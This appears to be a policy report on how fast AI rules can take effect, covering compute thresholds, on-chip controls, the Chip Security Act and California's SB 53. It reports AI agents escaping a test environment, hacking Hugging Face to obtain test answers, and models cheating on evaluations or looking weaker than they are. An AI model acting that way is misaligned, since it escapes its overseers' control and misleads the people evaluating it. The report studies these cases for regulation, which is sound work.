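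Outsiders had little chance of knowing this, and a threshold that only the developer can check depends heavily on the developer's honesty. Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, for example, put last year's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and marked the figure as speculative. Anthropic had corrected such an impression before, telling the programmer and blogger Simon Willison in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison 2025).

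The forecasts of model counts relied partly on such estimates, so they may be too high. Lower counts would mean less work for the regulator, but they would also make the threshold less effective, because more of the capable models would fall below it.

Anthropic supports a federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected on 30 November that this would subject smaller developers to rules meant for the most advanced systems, and that rich companies could absorb the cost more easily. He put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

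Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, since most of this year's Claude models were less than ten times over the proposed threshold, if they were over it at all. A hobbyist couldn't afford a 10²⁵ run either, since it takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, or some $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Sacks's objection is stronger when applied to the future, because the price of a 10²⁵ run will keep falling while the cost of complying may not. Exempting companies with low revenue from the heaviest duties, as California does, would answer much of his objection, but it would also exempt a low-revenue company with a dangerous model.

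### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Many supporters of compute thresholds have always seen them as a rough first filter that picks out models for testing, which then shows which of them are risky. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update the thresholds as technology and markets change, and combine them with other measures. Developers know their compute budget before training begins, so a threshold can apply before there is a model to test.

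Including harmless models in a filter of this kind does little damage if the first check is easy, but a dangerous model that it leaves out never gets a closer look. This is a good argument for a low threshold with light duties, such as notifying a regulator and running a standard set of tests, and for reserving heavier duties for models that do worryingly well on those tests. It also makes a threshold of 10²⁵ more sensible than one of 10²⁶, though V3 would have fallen below both.

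Governments can also change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can do so by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. California's procedure is slower because the Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definitions. The legislators knew that the threshold might become outdated. One of the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), says that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

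Whether to lower or raise the threshold depends on what it is meant to cover. To keep covering one dangerous capability, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall as methods improve. If the computing power needed fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be below 10²³ after four years. Epoch AI estimates that at least 324 models were probably above that level by May 2025. Nearly all of them must be harmless. To keep covering only the largest models, the threshold would have to rise with the biggest training runs. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI projected, it would reach about 4.5 × 10²⁸ after four years.

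Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that rises automatically. If a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far, it would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a small office could handle. Such a threshold suits risks that first appear at the frontier, such as loss of control. It would work poorly against a capability that is dangerous in itself, because models with that capability would fall outside the law once the frontier had moved far enough ahead, just when many more people could afford to train them.

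Lawmakers could avoid this conflict by adding a test of what a model can do. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan favours combining measures of a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Such tests would cover a capable model even if training it took little computing power. But they come late, they cost more than adding up chip-hours, and a developer could tune a model to look weaker than it is. The factors that California must consider when it revises its definitions also weigh against such tests. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, they include whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result.

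A law could avoid some of these difficulties by covering every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year, whatever any single model cost. This would include Anthropic without any argument over FLOP counts, and accountants could check the spending. It would not cover a small company that copied a model cheaply, so it is better suited to supervising the leading companies than to stopping a capability from spreading.

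Extra tests also need sensible limits. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, California said the incident fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). In November a state review went beyond adjusting definitions and recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage of development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would make the compute limit less important, although the state would still have to decide which models to test first.

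The best argument for controlling compute is that those who have the most of it usually reach new capabilities first. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a more than threefold increase each year. The owners can use that capacity for one enormous training run or thousands of experiments. Kaplan, whose disclosure did much to weaken compute thresholds, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

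A limit that covered everyone's compute would therefore postpone the next large model and probably also slow the discovery of better methods, so the cluster in the example would shrink more slowly. Export controls on one country cannot slow discovery in this way, because developers elsewhere keep finding methods that later spread. Even a limit on the leading American companies would leave much computing power free for research. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that adding Google's and Meta's AI labs would probably still leave the total under half.

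## How long it would take to build controls into chips

After a company sells an AI chip, officials seldom know where it is or what it is computing. Export controls rely on sellers to check their customers, and compute thresholds rely on developers to report how much compute they use. On-chip mechanisms would let officials check for themselves. These are functions in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) that report or restrict how people use the chip.

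*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed hardware controls on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Most of the controls that work today help a government supervise companies on its own territory. The controls an international treaty would need most, such as metering and off-switches, are among the least mature. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along.

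### Four mechanisms and what they could enforce

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a challenge, the chip answers with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. An answer from Beijing would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but can't make it seem nearer than it is. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the method doesn't reveal the chip's exact location or the data on it. GPS would not work, because its signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake.

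The check can support rules about where a chip may be, but it can't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rented a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip would still pass, because it is where its owner said it would be.

A usage licence is a signed permission that a chip needs to keep working. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip falls to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. Another design spreads 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which blocks an essential function until it receives a new authorisation. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. A government could refuse to renew the licences of smuggled chips, and the parties to a treaty could refuse to renew those of a member that broke it.

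A limit on linking chips would let each chip exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of others. One proposal would cap traffic with chips outside the group at 1 gigabyte per second. Owners could still run models inside the group but could not link thousands of chips for an ordinary large training run. Training methods that need little communication are already making such a limit less effective.

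Metering counts the operations a chip performs. To enforce a limit on a training run, a regulator would have to add up the counts from thousands of chips without counting anything twice, and work out which run they belonged to. Under one proposal, the firmware would save regular snapshots of the model during training, and inspectors would compare the records from a sample of chips with the developer's account.

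| Mechanism | What it could enforce | What current chips offer | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Limits on where chips may go | Enough for a firmware version | Near-term |
| Usage licence | Loss of use after smuggling or a breach | Secure start-up, but weak protection against a hostile owner | Requires research and development |
| Limit on linking | Maximum cluster size | Fast links within a group, but no enforced limit outside it | Speculative |
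| Metering | Limits on training compute | Counters that an owner could manipulate | Requires research and development |

### What firmware can do and what needs a new chip

Nvidia's H100 already has most of what a location check needs: secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, a start-up procedure that checks for signed firmware, and a way to prove to another computer what it is running. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank report, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Ansari adds that it would need several dozen servers around the world.

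*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's CSET, is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Its preferred system combines signals with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The two cost estimates may be compatible if inspectors account for most of the expense, since a few dozen servers are cheap to run.

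Metering is harder to add through firmware. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest of the proposed meters against a hostile owner. The chip also has a protected mode that could be used to prove to a regulator what work it had done. Frontier training uses thousands of chips at once, however, and this mode did not support groups of chips. Nvidia has suggested that a later generation would.

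A stronger meter would need a new design. In one proposal, a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case monitors everything that goes into and out of the AI chip. If someone opens the case, the processor wipes its secrets and can disable the chip permanently. Nobody has built one and tested it against physical attacks, or published how much it would slow the chip down. The processor's designers concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

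### From a design to millions of chips

Onni Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that chip owners would take another four years to adopt them widely. Ansari uses the same estimate. The table lists these periods alongside the other steps, some of which can overlap.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Firmware checks and other near-term export checks | About 1 year |
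| Research and chip design | 18 months to 4 years |
| Protection against physical attack | Possibly "several years" |
| Manufacture, sale and replacement of older chips | About 4 more years |
| Legal mandate, going by the Chip Security Act | 19 months in Congress so far, then 1 to 4 years |

The one-year figure comes from Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which lists only measures that officials could put in place in about that time.

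Ansari estimates that the most important new mechanisms would take six to eight years or more in total, so work that began in early 2027 would finish between 2033 and 2035, or later. By then it may be too late to require the mechanisms, because the plan depends on a few companies in the United States and allied countries making nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects the leverage this provides to last until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will still be about four years behind Nvidia at the end of the decade supports the later date. However, better algorithms and training spread over many sites could still weaken that leverage even if Huawei stays behind.

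A government could save time by passing the mandate while engineers are still developing the controls. Ansari advises against this because a duty to use technology that does not exist cannot be enforced and damages the regulator's credibility. The EU's experience with its missing standards supports this. But chip companies have little commercial reason to restrict their own products, and without the prospect of a mandate the work might never start. A law could instead set a date for deciding on the mandate and fund the research until then.

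### The chips already sold

Even a perfect mechanism built into new chips would not control the chips already sold and in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that these older chips would keep working for a long transition period.

Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power triples every year, the mechanism first ships after three years, and nobody retires a chip. If today's stock is 1, it will be 27 when the first chips with the mechanism go on sale and 243 two years later. The 27 units without the mechanism will then make up about 11% of the total. In general, if the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and the mechanism ships after *m* years, the uncovered stock is *g*ᵐ, and its share after another *n* years is 1/*g*ⁿ.

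Tripling is a reasonable assumption, since the capacity of the largest data centre has grown slightly faster than that since 2024. To forecast model counts, Kumar and Manning assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Uncovered stock if the mechanism ships after 1 year | After 3 years | Uncovered share two years after shipping starts |
|---|---|---|---|
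| 2-fold | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| 3-fold | 3 | 27 | 11% |
| 4-fold | 4 | 64 | 6% |

At the fourfold rate, the uncovered share is smaller but the uncovered stock is larger, at 64 times all the computing power in use today. Because that stock grows so quickly, starting early matters a lot. A firmware check that ships with new chips after one year leaves only a sixteenth as much computing power uncovered as a new chip design that takes three years.

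Retirement does little at first to reduce the number of uncovered chips. When the stock triples every year, two-thirds of the uncovered chips are less than a year old when the mechanism ships. If every chip lasts five years, only 4% of the uncovered stock will have been retired after two years and a third after four, with the rest retired during the fifth year. Five years is a plausible working life, since large cloud companies have generally written off servers over five or six years. However, a chip they discard may go to a second-hand buyer whom nobody supervises.

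Meanwhile, chips without the mechanism become more useful for reproducing an old capability. The training run in the earlier example, which takes 29,000 chips today, would take between 130 and 3,100 when the mechanism ships and between 4 and 710 two years after that. A stock of uncovered chips many times the size of today's could support a very large number of such runs. But the best model of 2031 will probably need a huge cluster of the newest chips, nearly all of them with the mechanism. On-chip controls are therefore much better suited to supervising frontier models than to keeping an existing capability rare.

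Firmware updates could in principle add controls to chips already in use, but owners would have to install the updates. Cloud companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia probably would, but smugglers would have good reason to refuse.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring the simplest of these controls. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips, which helps show whether someone has diverted them.

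Despite its name, the Chip Security Act would not require the mechanism to be in the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of their own chips, timed signals and other methods that the Commerce Department may choose. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes at length from the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the department would have one year after enactment to require the first mechanisms. The department would also have two years from enactment to study stronger mechanisms, which it "may" require during the following two years. Exporters would have to report chips whose location they could no longer confirm.

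The original bill allowed 180 days for the first step. Rehman assumes that industry pressure extended the deadline, which was already one year in an August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025). Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits would give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrived, and recommends surprise visits. These would be an easy improvement because the department could arrange them without a new chip or law.

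The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) carried a report that the bill would join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

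The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. Congress had not passed the bill by 9 December, and chip companies have blocked such measures before. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort that removed a similar measure from an earlier defence bill.

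If the final law keeps the March deadlines and the president signs it in December 2026, the first checks would have to start by December 2027, 31 months after Cotton introduced the bill. Stronger mechanisms might not be required until December 2030, and chips without them would remain common for years after that. The law would not cover chips that stay in the United States, or chips already abroad unless someone re-exports or transfers them.

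Some of the technology is already available. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Because customers run it themselves, it mostly helps honest ones. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays Bill Foster's account of technical talks with the company. Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the act, said that Nvidia's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", but put nothing in writing. Nvidia's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. The IAPS and CSET studies support Foster's view that location checks can work, but do not support him on how much smuggling they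 would stop.

### Checking data centres as well as chips

Governments could supervise large data centres without waiting for new chips. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In one study that Ansari cites, software identified AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody in the study was trying to hide their training. A customer could disguise the work or divide it among several cloud companies. They could split a training run the size of the one for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, into 58 pieces of 10²² FLOP each. The companies would have to share information to detect this.

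The Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement. It concludes that nobody can yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but that this should be possible after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a shared facility, inspected by both sides, to run the necessary checks without exposing either side's secrets.

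This forecast is more hopeful than Ansari's timetable partly because countries could add the verification hardware to existing sites instead of waiting for owners to replace their chips. Harack and colleagues were deliberately pessimistic in assuming that methods would improve fast and that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss, so their scheme has to cover small data centres too. But their forecast depends heavily on a "serious effort", and five years is long compared with the diffusion lags of recent models. Under the worst assumptions, inspectors would also have to find undeclared sites.

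By Ansari's own ratings, treaty inspections could start before on-chip metering is ready. Besides metering, inspectors would rely on physical visits, power monitoring and controls on chip factories, and versions of all three are possible now. Inspection is slow and needs many people, but frontier models are trained at a few very large sites. Inspectors could start with those sites and use on-chip records later, as the hardware improved.

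### Tampering, privacy and who holds the switch

A chip's owner has physical access to it and years in which to attack it. Ansari distinguishes attackers by their resources. Companies trying to save money will mostly look for weaknesses in software, which signed firmware can make hard to exploit. Well-funded criminals could use commercial equipment to disturb a chip's voltage or work out its secret key from its power use. A state laboratory could cut a chip open and rewire it, but doing this thousands of times would be uneconomic. Ansari therefore wants protection that ensures cheating costs more than complying and leaves traces inspectors can find, as nuclear inspections do.

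This is convincing for attacks that someone has to repeat on every chip. A flaw in the shared design is more dangerous, because one discovery may let attackers break into all of them. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive computing, and AI models now make such flaws easier to find. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could also set up a computer in Singapore to respond to location checks in its place. But most smugglers would have to stop their chips from responding at all, and each chip that didn't respond would give investigators a lead. Those leads are of little use without people to follow them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security was already short of staff.

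In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer, a government-relations professional, argues that tracking would create new vulnerabilities and impose heavy costs on trusted American companies. Hoefer prefers better customer vetting, oversight of resellers and monitoring of cloud services. Those measures would also catch illegal rental, which a location check misses, so they are worth having even if chips are tracked. However, vetting happens before a sale, while a location check can reveal what happened to the chip afterwards.

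A timed signal threatens privacy less than training records do, because it reveals only roughly where a chip is, while the records could expose a company's methods or a government's secrets. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replies that companies would do the checking themselves and could use audits at sites with no internet connection. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an even less intrusive method, in which neighbouring systems confirm that they are still together, so a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

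The power to switch chips off remotely raises a harder problem, because few countries would want to run hospitals or armies on hardware that Washington could disable. A future government could also use that power against critics or foreign competitors. Some designers would require most governments in a group to approve each licence, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

The Chip Security Act avoids most of this problem because it is narrow. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the law forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the act as requiring them. The limit is still sensible, because buyers are more likely to accept a chip that reports its location than one that a foreign government can shut down. But a location check only gives officials evidence, and a smuggled chip keeps running.

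American rules also do not bind chipmakers outside the system. Huawei produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia, but still enough each year to repeat today's training runs many times. Intrusive controls on Nvidia's chips would give foreign buyers a reason to choose Huawei's. A treaty covering Huawei's chips would need China's consent, and China is unlikely to accept a system that only American officials could operate.

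## Ways to have rules ready sooner

Redesigning chips to enforce AI rules would take six years or more. Governments can regulate companies and models faster, but most ways of speeding up shorten only one stage of the rule delay, and the time saved can be lost in the next stage. In October 2006, for example, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to write security rules for chemical plants that terrorists might attack, and the department published them in April 2007. Six years later it was still reviewing the plants' security plans, and the Government Accountability Office estimated that the rest would take another seven to nine years.

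### Learning about a risk sooner

California's SB 53 is supposed to shorten the first stage, recognition. Its "trust but verify" design comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom's experts wrote after he vetoed SB 1047. Ziosi and co-authors explain in their Carnegie study that AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can use that evidence to write better rules. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

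This duty did not cover the best-known incident so far, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well these agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to keep the agents off the internet. They exploited an unknown software flaw, got online and tried to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, according to KQED. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

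*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why a company may not have to report an incident. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company has to judge whether an incident meets these conditions before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to supply the information needed for that judgment.

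OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. If it had been required to report that within 15 days, the state would have known by mid-June, a month before the public did.

California also has trouble checking whether companies report what they should. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying.

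Even so, OpenAI's voluntary disclosure sped up lawmaking. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He named expert advisers five days later, and the state published its recommendations on 18 November. By 1 December, 19 weeks after OpenAI's statement, four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations.

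Broader reporting would be an easy improvement. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards, and report periodically on unreleased models. They would also let an agency adjust the list of reportable incidents as people learn which ones matter.

### Settling the duty in advance

A trigger-based rule takes the form "if a model shows capability X, duty Y applies". Legislators debate the duty before the capability exists, so officials need only a test result to apply it once the capability arrives. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends triggers that would automatically restrict access to a system or suspend it, but offers no evidence from practice.

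OpenAI has acted on a trigger it set for itself. In August 2026 it said that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached a preset "critical" threshold for hacking, and that it had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). The pause needed no new law, but OpenAI had written the threshold, ran the test and decided what to pause. The announcement also came after an unreleased OpenAI model had helped attack Hugging Face, so the trigger may have come too late.

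The federal government has a trigger too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and decide which score makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers of such models can then voluntarily give the government early access. Officials finished the framework in August, roughly on schedule, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Because they did not publish it, outsiders cannot judge whether the trigger works. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

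### One trigger from notice to duty

Suppose a law sets a limit on hacking ability, using AISI's 32-step simulated company network. A model is over the limit if it averages at least 16 steps over 60 attempts with its safeguards switched off. Its developer must then protect the weights against theft, check the identity of customers who use the model for security work, and report misuse.

| Step | Who does it | Evidence or result | Days |
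|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model is ready to test | Developer | Access to the model without safeguards | 2 |
| 60 attempts on the network | Public evaluator | Complete logs of every attempt | 14 |
| Check of the results | A second team, with the developer's comments | No cheating and no faulty set-up | 7 |
| Decision | Regulator | A published finding, without technical details | 2 |
| Start of the duty | Developer | Protected weights and customer checks | 5 |

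The periods in the table are invented, but the 30-day total is realistic. The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, which would be too short even for the first two steps. The second team is necessary because models cheat. Arnold and Llerena report METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

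Legislators would still need a year or two to pass the law, but they could pass it before anyone knew which model it would apply to first. After that, the relevant delay would be any time the developer takes to give notice, plus the month between that notice and the duty taking effect. The next table shows how much time this leaves before an open-weight model catches up, if that takes four or seven months, as it did for hacking in 2026.

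| What happens | Duty begins after | Time left if open models take 4 months | If they take 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt notice and test | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| Notice two months late | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Notice two months late, then three months to test and decide | 5 months | none, 1 month late | 2 months |
| Test misses the model and catches a stronger one five months later | 6 months | none, 2 months late | 1 month |

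The last row uses the actual record. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five months before Mythos Preview, the first model to take over the whole network. A law that applied only after a model had completed the takeover would have covered only Mythos Preview, and its duties would have begun in May 2026. The 16-step limit would have covered Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, so the duties would have begun in March, three months before the comparable open model GLM-5.2 came out. The lower limit seems better because the autumn's attackers mostly did familiar things faster, although it would also cover more models that nobody misuses.

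A test with too few attempts can also miss a dangerous model. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, so the evaluator should try at least as often as a plausible attacker would.

The Hugging Face breach began in this kind of test, so a law that requires such tests also needs to require a secure place to run them. Some triggers would also be much slower to test for than this one. To find out whether a model helps novices with biological work, evaluators may have to watch people in a laboratory for weeks or months.

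The duties would not bind foreign developers outside the law's reach, but the published finding would at least warn everyone else.

### Changing details without a new law

The capability limit in this example would need regular adjustment, as compute thresholds do. Before the European Commission changes its threshold by a delegated act, it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. If drafting takes three months, a new threshold could apply after seven to ten months, compared with 51 months for the original duties. That is fast enough to keep up with gradual change but too slow to respond to a single model, which the Commission can designate individually in less time.

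The Commission has had the delegated power to change the threshold since August 2024, but the threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls sixfold each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP then would need only about 1.5 × 10²³ now. The power has saved no time yet because the Commission still has to decide to use it.

SB 53 delegates less authority. The Office of Emergency Services can accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's if they are at least as strict, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. But only the legislature can change which models and incidents the law covers. After the Hugging Face breach, an agency with the power to revise the list of incidents could have started revising it the same day.

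### Emergency orders

The fastest rule of 2026 was an export control on two AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day. DW reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, among other conditions.

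OpenAI was also affected. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after the government's treatment of Anthropic, the framework is voluntary in name only.

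The letter worked as an emergency measure, restricting a model within a day, which no legislature could have done. There is much less evidence that it made anyone safer. It did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking ability, and AI-assisted attacks still rose that autumn. It also cut off people who were using Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws, although a small group of American security companies regained access to Mythos 5 before the controls ended. The strongest case for such an order is that it allows time for a specific task, such as fixing a flaw in a model's safeguards.

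### Evaluators who are already at work

Britain set up AISI in 2023 without a law requiring companies to submit models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI already had the staff, the simulated networks and a working relationship with the company, and it published its results that month. The European Commission has far stronger legal powers, but it confirmed an agreement on access to the model only on 1 June, according to PPC Land, almost eight weeks after the announcement. Access is only part of the work, but eight weeks is twice as long as the whole trigger described above would take.

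Trained AI auditors are hard to find quickly. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, starting later so that the new profession could grow, according to the California State Assembly. The final law left the audits out, so the state lost a reason to build the profession. California has since passed two laws to recognise independent verifiers and register AI auditors, and Governor Newsom told agencies to speed up both, his office announced in November.

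Newsom also wants agencies to prepare for laws before they pass. *With Becerra in the wings* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 1 December that Newsom planned an order allowing agencies to start the administrative work on the new bills, so that they could "hit the ground running". Ideally, he would have the bills passed in a special session, which he said would let them take effect immediately. The decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Some of the early work may be wasted if the bills change or fail, but losing a few months of staff time is a smaller loss than a year's delay.

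### What can go wrong with fast rules

A rule written in a hurry can cover the wrong thing, and lawmakers who copy it repeat the mistake. Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The shared text made the three laws easier to pass, but arguably none of them covers the Hugging Face breach. Lawmakers may now make the opposite mistake and focus new rules so narrowly on escapes from test environments that they neglect other dangers. Carvão and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that vivid risks can distort regulators' priorities.

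Speed can also favour large companies. A legislature in a hurry relies on whoever already has the expertise, and the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the firms it is meant to restrain. Carvão and colleagues point out that such capture can happen without corruption, through specialist knowledge and people changing jobs. The Carnegie study discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has gone to OpenAI, and another writer now works for the state office that receives SB 53 reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though they don't show bias.

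OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI may well have changed its mind because of the breach, but it could also afford new duties more easily than a small competitor. A capability trigger reduces this advantage if the state pays for the test, because a small developer whose model stays below the limit then has little else to do.

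The most serious objection is that a president could abuse this power. The June order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), yet ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. The government did not publish its letter, and Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department at the time, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the restriction was a security measure or a punishment. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of President Trump, accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate but is concerned that a president could use the same secret process to hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's.

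### Expiry dates, reviews and judges

A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, limits the damage from a bad rule but can also end a good one. The chemical security rules of 2007 depended on a law that would expire unless Congress extended it, which Congress did several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator blocked it, and the Department of Homeland Security lost its power to inspect the plants.

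The expiry date also has to allow for the time lawmaking takes. If a state needs 22 months to write a law and the law expires after 24, legislators must start on the replacement after two months, before they have learned much from the first version. A four-year limit gives them 26 months of experience. The EU avoids an accidental lapse by making renewal automatic. The Commission's power to change the AI Act's threshold lasts five years and then renews unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it earlier. Automatic renewal is safer where a legislature often fails to act, but it makes a poor rule more likely to survive.

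Scheduled reviews let officials correct a rule while it stays in force. Xavier suggests reviewing AI rules every three or six months. That seems reasonable for a list of reportable incidents, but a developer planning a year-long project needs to know which duties will apply when it ends. Officials could review everything twice a year and change the costly duties only once a year. They also need information for these reviews. SB 53 requires an annual report on incidents to the governor and legislature, starting in 2027, but the report will be of little use if the state never learns of the most instructive incidents.

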